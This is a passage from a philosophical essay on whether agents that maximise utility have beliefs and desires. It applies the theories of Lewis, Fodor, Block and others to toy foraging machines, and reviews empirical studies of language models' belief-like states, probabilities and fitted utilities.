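David Lewis agreed that rationality is built into the ideas of belief and desire, but he insisted that beliefs and desires are inner states that cause behaviour. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* explains that, on Lewis's theory, they are whatever states play the roles that common-sense psychology gives them. These roles connect the senses, earlier and later beliefs, and action.

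The central requirement, in simplified form, concerns a probability function P and a utility function U. A state counts as the system of beliefs and desires ⟨P, U⟩ only if, whenever evidence e arrives,

- the state gives way to one that counts as P updated on e, with the same U
- the new state causes behaviour that maximises expected utility by the updated numbers.

Before it sees a cue, the planner can assign a probability of 0.5 to a red cue and 0.4 to a red cue with food on the left. When red appears, its probability for food on the left becomes 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, and it goes left, as it should. The other two machines also meet the requirement in this case, because red puts each into a state that makes it go left. But the requirement covers every kind of evidence, including evidence that a food's value has changed. Only the planner has a state that can record such a change, though a value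 table that keeps learning will gradually adjust.

Lewis treated the whole system of beliefs and desires as the basic unit, and thought it might or might not divide into parts with contents of their own. So on his theory, the machine isn't disqualified just because nobody can split the value table's 4 into a credence and a utility. But the table as a whole responds to very little, which does count against the machine.

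Many pairs of P and U can meet the requirement equally well, and Lewis chose among them by preferring beliefs and desires that make sense for the creature. His example of a desire that doesn't make sense is a basic craving for a saucer of mud. A basic craving for empty food patches presumably wouldn't make sense either.

Lewis's theory also helps to settle whether the planner with one reversed connection loves food but pursues it badly, or hates food and succeeds in avoiding it. He defined a state's role by what the state typically does in creatures of the same kind. If the reversed connection is a rare fault among planners, a stored 10 typically sends planners towards food, so the faulty planner wants food too. It then has the same beliefs and desires as a normal planner, and the reversed connection, which is neither a belief nor a desire, explains why only the normal planner eats. In that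 case, the exclusion reading of the thesis is false.

If every planner had the reversed connection, the typical role would be reversed too, and they would all hate food. It seems odd that a machine's desires should depend on how other machines work, but Lewis accepted the same kind of dependence for people. He thought a man could want fame because he was in a state that amounts to wanting fame in most people, even if nothing in his own behaviour suggested it.

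### Representations and feelings

Representationalists require something more definite inside the system. *AI Wellbeing* quotes three conditions that the philosopher Jerry Fodor set for beliefs and desires in 1987. They must be states that can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied, and they must have causal powers. Common-sense psychological generalisations, such as that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want, must also be largely true of them.

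The planner's records meet these conditions. The 4 in the value table can be too high or too low, and it helps to cause the machine's choices, but it doesn't fit the common-sense generalisations. One of these is that someone who stops wanting a food will stop going out of their way for it, whereas a machine using the value table keeps making the same choices until the table's numbers change. The rule "red, left" isn't true or false. One could call it a desire to go left, which going left satisfies, but no belief combines with it to produce the movement.

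Fodor's theory was that thoughts are like sentences in the brain, but Dennett gives a reason for caution. When people are asked to put a desire into precise words, they often make it more precise than it was. Someone who wants baked beans, for example, does not want a particular number of them. Sentences may therefore be a poor model for most beliefs and desires, even in creatures that talk.

Some theories also tie belief or desire to conscious experience. According to the hedonic theory of desire, to want something to be true is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true. Eric Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* treats belief as a cluster of dispositions that people associate with it, including dispositions to have certain experiences. Nobody could list the whole cluster. On this account, a creature with some of the dispositions but no experiences would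 be a borderline believer.

If desire requires pleasure and the foragers feel nothing, then all three maximise without desires and the rival view is right. *AI Wellbeing* objects that a person could want to act from duty, and do so, without any pleasure. It adds that if intelligent aliens arrived, we could know that they had beliefs and desires while still wondering whether they were conscious. These examples make the hedonic theory hard to accept as an account of all desire. They have less force against Schwitzgebel, who can say that the aliens are clearly close to being believers.

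| What belief and desire require | Planner | Value table | Rule-follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositions to act | yes | yes | yes |
| Ascription that improves prediction | yes, slightly | no, it misleads when worths change | no, two rules do as well |
| The right functional role | mostly | partly, if it keeps learning | hardly |
| Representations that common-sense psychology fits | yes | no | no |
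| Conscious feeling | no, or borderline | no | no |

The thermostat gets much the same verdicts as the rule-follower, for the same reasons.

### A machine that looks everything up

The rule-follower's small size may not be the only reason it does badly. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines an enormous machine of the same type that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. English has finitely many words and people can type only so fast, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Programmers list all those in which the machine's side is sensible, perhaps by imagining what somebody's Aunt Bertha would reply. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that start with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It does the same after every further sentence, using only conversations that match everything typed so far.

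Nobody could build this machine, because even if the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, the programmers would need 10³⁰ replies for the tenth turn alone. But Block is asking what intelligence consists in, so the machine only needs to be possible in principle. It would converse as sensibly as a person, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processes that produce it.

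One objection is that by this standard every programmed machine has only its programmers' intelligence. Block replies that a machine with its own ways of learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own. But if his machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers has already thought of that pun. Block compares his machine to Jones, who looks like a genius until someone discovers that he is playing two chess grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves against the other.

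*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Its behaviour differs in at least one way, since it has nothing to say after an hour. Block answers that the programmers could prepare for a test of any given length, though any list they prepared would still be finite.

Block's conclusion is about intelligence, but his machine is also a good test for theories of belief. On Stalnaker's paired definitions, it has all of Aunt Bertha's beliefs and desires, at least those that show in conversation. It also passes Dennett's test, because treating it as Aunt Bertha is the only practical way to predict its replies. Dennett could respond that such a machine is impossible in practice. Small increases in what a system has to handle can multiply its complexity many times over, so anything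 that really predicts like a person must have some compact way of representing the world. This is a strong reason to expect real machines that talk sensibly to have beliefs, but it doesn't settle whether a machine without such a compact representation would have them.

Lewis's requirement doesn't clearly exclude the machine either. Each new sentence changes the machine's place in its list, and each place leads to a reply that fits what Aunt Bertha would by then believe and want. To exclude the machine, Lewis would have to say more about how a system of beliefs divides into parts, and he thought that common sense left this open. Fodor's conditions exclude it more easily, because the list contains "there is milk in the fridge" in some conversations and "there is no milk in the fridge" in others, and each sentence does nothing except appear on the screen when the machine reaches it.

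If Fodor is right, a machine with no beliefs or desires of its own could in principle behave optimally however complicated its environment was. The indispensability reading would then not hold for every possible system, though it might still hold for every system that is small enough to exist and has to cope with a complicated world. Defenders of this reading could add that a full explanation of the machine's good replies includes the programmers' beliefs and desires.

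### Whether beliefs are inner causes

So far both sides have assumed that any beliefs a system has are among the inner states that make it act. Some philosophers reject this assumption even for people.

In *The Nature of Believing*, Hunter argues that believing is being in a position to act, think and feel in light of a possibility, and is not an object inside a person. Hunter compares believing to owning. If Ingrid owns twenty books, we can count the books but not the ownings. Likewise, we can count the things Jones believes, but it makes no sense to ask whether she has one believing or five that the 504 streetcar stops at Garden Avenue. Hunter thinks that coming to believe something gives a person reasons to use the powers she has without changing those powers, much as arriving in London gives Tamar the opportunity to ride the tube but no new ability.

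The counting argument doesn't show that beliefs cause nothing. We can't count the heats in a stove either, but its heat still burns people, and Hunter grants that some such qualities have effects. The case therefore rests on the comparison with London, which is weaker. Tamar's opportunity comes from her surroundings, but two skaters on the same ice can differ over whether it is thin, and only the one who thinks it is thin skates warily. Since their surroundings are the same, some difference between the skaters must explain this. Hunter says that the skater's reason for skating warily, rather than the wary skating itself, reveals the belief. That may be right about how we recognise beliefs, but it doesn't explain why only one skater slows down.

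Hunter's account of desire is even further from the usual one. On this account, to want something is to lack it and need it in order to be good in some way, so a plant in the shade wants sunlight even though it knows and believes nothing. A forager with a flat battery presumably wants charge too, whichever design it has, and its want is a fact about its condition rather than a state that steers it.

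Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, makes the more limited claim that there is no good evidence that ordinary people think of beliefs as inner causes of behaviour, an assumption for which many psychologists cite Davidson. He distinguishes dependence, where one event wouldn't have happened without another, from production, where one event is part of the mechanism that brings another about. For example, Curry's niece confesses to her mother that she has done something wrong, and he explains this by her belief that her mother loves her unconditionally. He means that she wouldn't have confessed without that belief, and that the confession fits a pattern in which she also feels safe with her mother and tells her about everything important. He need not be claiming anything about the mechanism in her head. Curry adds that Davidson himself took beliefs to be dispositions, and thought that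 events such as noticing or remembering something produced behaviour.

If Hunter is right, the belief-desire thesis is false, because no inner state that causes behaviour is a belief. This would give the rival view only limited support, because the two kinds of explanation would not compete. Citing people's beliefs would give their reasons, while citing a maximiser's mechanism would give the causes of its movements. Curry's argument is a weaker objection to the thesis, because it concerns how ordinary people think of beliefs and leaves open whether scientists will find inner states that function as beliefs. An engineer could already find such a state in the planner by changing the stored probabilities and watching the machine's choices change.

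### Desires and welfare

According to desire-satisfaction theories of welfare, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. On these theories, taking food away from the rule-follower makes it worse off if it wants the food, but it has no welfare to reduce if it maximises utility without wanting anything. Defenders of these theories point to cases such as Stoicus, an imaginary man who wants peace and quiet instead of pleasure, gets what he wants and dies happy. His life seems to have gone well for him although it contained no sensory pleasure.

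Some desires in Stalnaker's sense may not matter to welfare, however. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off. Doing so wouldn't obviously improve his life. Chris Heathwood therefore distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it, and holds that only attraction matters to welfare. *AI Wellbeing*, by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, suggests that an agent is genuinely attracted to an act when it arrives at the act by reasoning towards its basic goals, which excludes rote habits. If so, the planner may have desires that matter to its welfare while the rule-follower does not, even if Stalnaker is right that both have desires.

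Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini focus mainly on language agents, programs that equip a language model with a memory and a way to plan. Their example is Smallville, a simulated town that other researchers built in 2023. One agent there began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and used the answers in its plans. The agents store what they have observed and what they want as English sentences, and these sentences affect what they do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents have beliefs and desires on nearly all the leading theories, including Fodor's. If anything that can get what it wants can have welfare, these agents can have it too.

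The obvious objection is that only conscious things can have welfare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject this requirement, though they also think language agents might be conscious on some theories. Most philosophers of welfare accept that a life can get better or worse with no change in experience, as when someone's desire comes true while they sleep. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask why experience should be needed for being able to benefit if it isn't needed for the benefit itself. Requiring only the capacity for consciousness, which the sleeper still has, would let a creature that never used that capacity have welfare without ever feeling anything, which undermines the reason for the requirement.

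Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a creature that behaves exactly like a human being but has no experiences. They then give it one permanent experience, of a plain white visual field. This experience seems too irrelevant to make satisfying the creature's desires good for it. That is a good argument against requiring just any experience, but not against requiring that the desires themselves involve feeling, because the white field has nothing to do with what the creature wants. The philosopher Eden Lin has proposed a similar requirement, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini dismiss as ad hoc. That seems too quick, because Heathwood already had a separate reason to count only genuine attraction. If attraction has to be felt, a language agent that feels nothing has none.

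Their account also risks implying that companies and characters in novels have welfare. To avoid this, they suggest that a system has beliefs and desires only if we can explain its behaviour without citing someone else's thoughts about that behaviour. A puppet fails this test because the puppeteer plans each of its movements. Block's machine would also fail, as would a rule-follower whose builder wrote the rule "red, left". But a machine that learned the same rule by trial and error would pass. So two machines that now work identically could differ in whether they have desires. Papineau's theory gives the same awkward result for a planner that came about by accident.

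Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't claim to have proved that any AI system has welfare, but they think a probability of at least 10 per cent is reasonable for some. They compare this to being offered ten dollars to press a button that will torture the figure in a video, which has a 10 per cent chance of being a real person and is otherwise a dummy. Pressing the button would clearly be wrong. The comparison supports some caution, but it is persuasive largely because torture is so bad. Keeping a forager from its food might frustrate only a desire that it doesn't feel, and a 10 per cent chance of that is a much weaker reason for caution. The reason is stronger if there are millions of such agents, as they expect.

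## Language models: evidence from inside and from behaviour

Anyone who could read a forager's memory would know which of the three machines it was. Language models are harder to classify, because nobody wrote down what the numbers inside them stand for. A model takes in text, turns each word into a long list of numbers, transforms these lists through a series of layers and gives every possible next word a probability. Researchers can copy the numbers at any layer, called activations, or change them and see how the model's behaviour changes. Nobody can do this to a human brain nearly as precisely, so language models are a good place to look for the inner states that the belief-desire thesis describes.

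### What a belief inside a model would have to do

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to be right.
- Coherence: if the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence makes no difference.
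- Uniformity: the state has the same form for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the state helps to determine what the model outputs.

A state can meet each condition more or less fully. The planner's stored probabilities do well on all four. Its 0.8 is correct, the 0.8 and the 0.2 add up to 1, the probabilities after blue have the same form, and the planner uses them to choose. The value table's 4 accurately estimates the payoff, and the machine uses it. But the 4 is not a degree of confidence, so it and the 2 don't have to add up to any particular total.

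Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because they want beliefs to explain success. If a state is often wrong and its errors make no difference to how well the model performs, something else explains the performance. Their reasoning resembles the argument from successful action, except that they think true beliefs could explain a model's skill even if the model had no desires. A state that met all four conditions would therefore support only the belief half of the belief-desire thesis.

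### Probes for truth

Researchers usually look for such a state with a probe, a small separate program that receives a model's activations but not the sentence that produced them. The probe learns from labelled examples to distinguish activations produced by true sentences from those produced by false ones. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that seemed to do this very well.

Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the test sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly" but none containing "not". When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about as good as guessing. The probes did this badly even after some training on other negated sentences.

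Collin Burns and colleagues developed a second method, which needed no labels. They looked for a feature of the activations that was coherent, for instance one that assigned opposite truth values to a sentence and its negation. This method proved fragile too. Herrmann and Levinstein's explanation is that many things besides belief are coherent. In a consistent work of fiction, for example, a sentence and its negation also have opposite truth values.

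Later work suggests how a probe could do so well on plain sentences and so badly on negated ones. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report a finding by Bürger and colleagues that models track truth along two directions in the space of activations. One is a general direction, and the other depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. In a simplified version, each sentence has a score of +1 or −1 on each:

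| Sentence | General direction | Negation-sensitive direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, plain | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| False, plain | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| True, negated | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| False, negated | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The two scores always agree on sentences without negation, so a probe trained only on such sentences could learn to use either score or their sum. A probe that uses the sum does no better than chance on negated sentences, and one that uses only the second score gets them all wrong. The early failures therefore showed that the probes had not isolated truth, but they did not show that the models had no representation of it.

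Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four conditions in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, a paper for the computational linguistics conference ACL. They trained linear probes, which look for a single direction in a model's activations, on both the running totals passed from layer to layer and the outputs of single attention heads, the components that move information between words. Large models did well on accuracy, and coherence was moderate. Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects, as uniformity requires. To test use, the researchers steered the models by pushing the activations along a probe's direction while the model ran, and this reliably changed the models' later behaviour. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads.

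This is good evidence for belief-like states, and it comes from inside the models, as the belief-desire thesis requires. But a state might meet the use condition without being a belief. A belief like the planner's 0.8 can serve different goals, such as finding food or finding an empty patch. If steering makes a model call false sentences true, the researchers may have altered a belief of this kind, or only a tendency to give a certain answer. To tell which, they would have to steer the same state while varying the model's goal.

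### Whether stated probabilities fit decisions

Researchers can also ask a model how likely something is and check whether its decisions fit the answer. Yamin, Tang and colleagues did this with four medical tasks in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (February 2026). Two tasks used real data on heart disease and diabetes, and two used an expert's statistical models of fever and crying in children. In one conversation, the language model gave the probability that a patient had the condition. In a separate one, it chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. The researchers tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort.

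They assumed nothing about what the models valued. They asked whether the answers could come from any agent that believed the stated probabilities and maximised expected utility, apart from some random variation in its choices. They even allowed the agent to distort probabilities the way people do when they dislike risk.

Their main test uses the fact that such an agent can respond to the truth only through its beliefs. Suppose a forager reports a credence of 0.8 after every red cue. If it goes left on 95 per cent of the red trials when food is there, but on only 70 per cent when it isn't, it must have information about the food that its reported credence leaves out. Likewise, once we know the probability a model gave that a patient was ill, learning whether the patient was ill shouldn't help us predict the model's decision.

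Knowing the true diagnosis improved the predictions in all 16 combinations of model and task. By one measure of prediction error, the improvement was too small to be useful in several combinations, but in the worst it reduced the error by 23 per cent. The improvement was usually smaller when the predictions also took account of the patient's recorded details, but it remained statistically significant in 12 of the 16 combinations.

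Another test follows from the formula for expected utility. If p is the probability that the patient is ill, the advantage of diagnosing the illness over ruling it out is

p · a + (1 − p) · b

where a is how much better the diagnosis is if the patient is ill, and b how much better it is if the patient is well (normally a negative number). Whatever a and b are, this is a straight line. As p rises, a diagnosis must become steadily more attractive or steadily less so. The models nearly always passed this test for the choice between diagnosing and ruling out. The exception was Llama on diabetes, which failed in half the comparisons. Failures were more common when one of the options was to decline to decide, but GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had none.

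The stated probabilities are therefore not exactly the beliefs of any utility maximiser of this kind, though they are often close. This favours neither side, because the tests can't distinguish a model that maximises using beliefs it reports badly from one that reports its beliefs well but fails to maximise. Passing would also have proved little, because an agent that picked its probabilities and decisions at random would pass the main test.

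Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with one another. If half the patients are over 50, and a model gives a probability of 30 per cent for them and 10 per cent for the rest, it should give 20 per cent for a patient of unknown age. The models were often far off, and those whose decisions best fitted their probabilities were no more consistent, so a state can apparently do well on use but poorly on coherence.

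### One belief behind many decisions

A less demanding question is whether a single degree of belief lies behind a model's decisions, even if the model doesn't report it exactly. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this in September on nine models. They used 500 patients who might have kidney disease, 500 players who might be the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and 500 social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. For each case, the model answered 16 separate prompts, three asking how likely something was and 13 asking for a decision.

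Twelve of the decisions stated the payoffs or the standard to apply. Some, for example, offered a bet that gains r points if the event happens and loses one point if it doesn't. Such a bet is worth taking when the probability is above 1/(r + 1). Here is what a model with a credence of 0.15 should do:

| Points gained (r) | Take the bet if the probability is above | With a credence of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
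| 2 | 33.3% | refuse |
| 4 | 20% | refuse |
| 9 | 10% | accept |
| 19 | 5% | accept |

Other prompts set the same four thresholds in different words, either by giving the threshold directly or by making it r times as bad to miss a real case as to raise a false alarm.

From some of a model's answers about a case, the researchers inferred one number between 0 and 1, z, and used it to predict the other answers. Their formula was

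logit(probability of acting) = α + β · logit(z)

where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x), and β is positive. The chance of acting therefore rises with z and passes one half at some threshold. This restriction matters, because with a sufficiently complicated formula a single number could encode any behaviour at all.

For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Using two hidden numbers instead of one didn't noticeably improve them. The predictions were also accurate for an unfamiliar kind of case with an unfamiliar wording. In the best models, one stated probability recovered over 90 per cent of the predictive performance. Weaker models were much less predictable, and the wording affected them more. They often needed a higher probability before acting if the prompt described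 the decision as a bet.

Of the behavioural results, this one most favours separate beliefs. One number for each case fitted decisions under four sets of payoffs, which the planner's stored probabilities would do but the value table's numbers would not. The result is much weaker evidence about desires, because the prompts supplied the payoffs. Also, an observer infers z from the outputs, and Smolin and Wilder leave open whether the model has a matching internal state. Even so, it would be strange for a model to produce such orderly decisions across thousands of new prompts without something inside it carrying the information.

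### Priorities that a model can't fully report

Freedman and Toni (June 2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, looked for a weaker kind of belief, consisting only of a stable pattern of behaviour. They had four models, each with and without extended reasoning, choose between two drugs, two policies or two software packages. Each option had a low, medium or high level of four attributes, and every pair involved a trade-off. For drugs, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the aim was the best outcome for patients over five years.

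They used 400 problems in each theme to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute. Suppose a model's weights are 2 for efficacy and 1.5 for safety, drug A is one level better on efficacy, and drug B is two levels better on safety. The total in favour of A is 2 × 1 − 1.5 × 2 = −1, which their formula converts into a 27 per cent chance of choosing A. Safety contributes most to the choice of B, so it counts as the main driver.

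The weights predicted 80.4 per cent of choices on new problems, and a rule that treated all four attributes equally did clearly worse. But the attribute the models named as most important matched the inferred main driver only 61 per cent of the time. Some of these mismatches were near ties, and disagreement fell to about 11 per cent where one attribute stood out most clearly. For 314 mismatches, the researchers removed the information about either the inferred driver or the named attribute. Removing the inferred driver changed the choice in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent for the named attribute.

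The weights help to explain the choices, but it is unclear why they should count as beliefs. A high weight on safety could be a belief that safety helps patients a lot over five years, or a desire for safety itself. The instructions make the belief reading more natural, but the choices fit both. The experiment establishes a fairly stable disposition to weigh attributes in a certain way. This supports explaining the choices by a maximiser property, but does not distinguish beliefs from desires.

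### Utilities fitted to choices

Other researchers have looked for desires more directly. In 2025 Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a ceramic mug or physicists discovering a new particle, and had them pick the one they preferred. They repeated each comparison 20 times, swapping the order of the options half the time. They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the choices. In their formula, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and

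probability of preferring x to y = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a value. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time.

Utilities fitted to some of GPT-4o's comparisons correctly predicted 92 per cent of the others, compared with 50.3 per cent for answers generated at random. The largest models had circular preferences over fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes.

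These results favour a maximiser property only in the weakest sense, a pattern in choices. A system that stored only a ranking of the 500 outcomes would produce the same pattern. Gambles are more informative. For an expected-utility maximiser, the utility of a 50 per cent chance of $100 should lie halfway between the utilities of $100 and of nothing. More capable models came closer to satisfying equations of this kind. The same trend appeared when the prompt gave no probabilities and the model had to estimate them. A system that combined separate credences and utilities would behave this way, though other pairs of credences and utilities could fit the same choices.

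Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes to read the utilities from the models' activations. In a model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the probes predicted choices barely better than guessing. In one with 70 billion, they did almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to its choices. But a probe can find information that a model never uses. Showing that these activations work like desires would require changing them and checking whether the model's choices change accordingly.

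The researchers retrained an 8-billion-parameter model to choose like a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. This shows that training can change a model's preferences, but not which state is responsible. Before the retraining, the model picked the option with the highest fitted utility on only 36.6 per cent of open-ended questions. Larger models did so more often, but this model's fitted utilities explained its forced choices much better than its answers to open-ended questions.

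### Preferences that shift with the wording

In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) fitted utilities to a simpler choice, the dictator game. One player decides how much of a pot of money to offer another, and keeps everything if the other refuses. A player who cares only about money should therefore offer nothing.

Some prompts had the model advise the first player. Others had it play that role, either in a game described as "between us" or in one described from outside. For four of the models, the fitted offers, as a share of the pot, were roughly these:

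| Model | Adviser | Player, first person | Player, third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |

The size of the pot made almost no difference. To describe the choices, the researchers used a utility function in which p is the share offered:

v(p) = (1 − p) − α · max(1 − 2p, 0) − β · max(2p − 1, 0)

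The first term is the money the player keeps. The second is a penalty for keeping more than half, and the third is a penalty for keeping less. Keeping everything has a value of 1 − α and an equal split has 0.5, so the equal split is better whenever α is above 0.5. The estimate of α was about 1.5 for Microsoft's Phi 4 and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick, which usually kept most of the money. A recent analysis of experiments on people estimated it at about 0.42. If α measures how much a player cares about equality, most of the models cared more about it than people typically do.

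There are reasons to doubt that they do. The models often referred to research on such games when they explained their offers, so some may have been repeating what they had read about how people play. When Cook and colleagues disguised the game, for example as a currency exchange, the offers became more selfish. Choices in a simulated job search, which involves a series of decisions, were harder to fit with any stable utilities.

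A model could choose differently as an adviser and as a player while having the same desires. A generous person might tell a friend who asked for the most profitable strategy to keep everything. The prompts may have changed what the model took its task to be, and a sensible theory of desire allows for that. The disguised game is stronger evidence against stable desires, provided that the model understood that the payoffs were the same. On the whole, the results suggest that the model is disposed to maximise something within each framing, and they count against the view that one lasting set of desires explains its choices in all of them.

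### Why word prediction may be exploitable

Simon Goldstein, who co-wrote *AI Wellbeing*, thinks that shifting preferences are built into the way language models work. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, he argues that choosing the most probable description of an act is structurally different from choosing the act with the highest expected value.

The proof makes two main assumptions. The first is that the model's probabilities for words are consistent with what the words mean, so that its probability for "yes" to one question equals its probability for "no" to the opposite question. The second is that the model is sufficiently uncertain. In the simplest version, the model also always outputs its most probable answer.

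Suppose a model's answers to questions about three options reflect these probabilities for different rankings:

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

The rankings that put A above B have a total probability of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the model picks A over B. The total is also 0.6 for B over C and for C over A. The model therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, although every ranking in the table is consistent. Majority votes can form cycles in the same way. Someone could charge the model a small fee for each swap and lead it back to the option it started with, so that it would lose money on every round.

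A similar problem affects its estimates of probability. Suppose A and B can't both happen, and the model is unsure which of three forecasts is right:

| Forecast | Its probability | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The most probable answer is 30 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B, but only 30 per cent for "A or B", because two of the forecasts agree on that figure. If the model trades bets that pay $100 at these prices, it buys the bets on A and B for $70 in total and sells the bet on "A or B" for $30. It must pay out any winnings from the first two bets on the third, so it loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty would average the forecasts and get 21 per cent for A, 25 per cent for B and 46 per cent for "A or B", which nobody could exploit.

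The mathematics is right but applies only to models that are uncertain in this way. If one ranking had a probability above one half, the model would follow it in every comparison and no cycle could arise. Goldstein argues that training pushes models towards uncertainty, but cycles are rare in Mazeika and colleagues' largest models, which suggests that the problem seldom arises for ordinary outcomes. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can also calculate the average, and "21 per cent" may then be by far the most probable next thing to write.

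Goldstein also grants that the proof mainly concerns answers from separate conversations. Within one conversation, a model can take its earlier answers into account. So the agent may be the model in one conversation, rather than the model itself, and may disappear when the conversation ends. Smolin and Wilder's experiment offers some support for this. They had two models reason about the same case several times and then asked for probabilities. About half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer.

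If the proof applies, it counts against a strict maximiser property, since nothing with cyclical preferences maximises a fixed utility function over those options. Goldstein thinks it also counts against models having beliefs and desires. He argues that even if activations have the structure of probabilities, they don't play the role of beliefs, because a model selects its outputs by their probability and without reference to any desire. But selecting an output is only the last step of the process, and to work out which word is most probable, a model may first have to work out which act is best. People, too, have beliefs and desires without being perfectly consistent. The proof is therefore stronger evidence against models being ideal maximisers than against their having beliefs and desires.

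### Anchoring internal evidence in behaviour

Friedman and Duede report that Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have internal representations on various theories of what a representation is, but that the evidence is unclear on whether models use them to guide action as beliefs do. This is a fair judgement on the early probes. The steering results now make a stronger, though not conclusive, case that models do use them this way.

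Friedman and Duede doubt that more internal evidence of the same kind would settle the matter, because researchers using a probe could mistake acceptance for belief. To accept something is to treat it as true for some practical purpose, as a lawyer may treat a client as innocent in court without believing it. Like belief, acceptance could be coherent, cover many subjects and guide behaviour. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one situation to another, whereas acceptance changes with what is at stake. To find out which a model has, researchers must watch what it does as the stakes and the evidence change.

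They make a similar point about intentions. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, researchers can find activations that represent the final word before the model writes it. But a rhyme the model doesn't use may also influence the line. Williams, another philosopher, takes this as a sign that the model isn't committed to its choice in the way an intention requires. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep another plan available while carrying out the first. The activations alone don't show whether the model is uncommitted or is committed to one word while keeping another available.

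Friedman and Duede take their model for better research from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find things in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Scientists had studied the fish's responses by applying signals to the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish catch prey that such signals mostly serve communication, and that prey produces signals that affect a much smaller area. When they applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede recommend varying a language model's training, its prompts, the tools available to it and how much of the earlier conversation it can see.

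They are right that behaviour has to guide the search, but studying behaviour can't replace the search, because a planner and a long enough list of rules can behave identically. Friedman and Duede set aside the question of mental states and study what models do, which may be sensible for deciding when to trust a model. It wouldn't settle the belief-desire thesis, which is about what causes behaviour.

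The two kinds of evidence would be most useful together. Researchers could give a model Smolin and Wilder's 13 decisions about a patient and then steer the state that seems to represent whether the patient is ill. If that state is a belief, a small push should change only the decisions whose thresholds lie between the old and new probabilities. For example, raising the probability from 0.15 to 0.25 should make the model accept the bet that gains 4 points but still refuse the one that gains 2. If the push made the model more willing to act whatever the payoffs, the state would be more like a habit. Researchers could test for desires in a similar way, by altering the states from which Mazeika and colleagues read utilities and checking whether choices between gambles changed in proportion to the probabilities.
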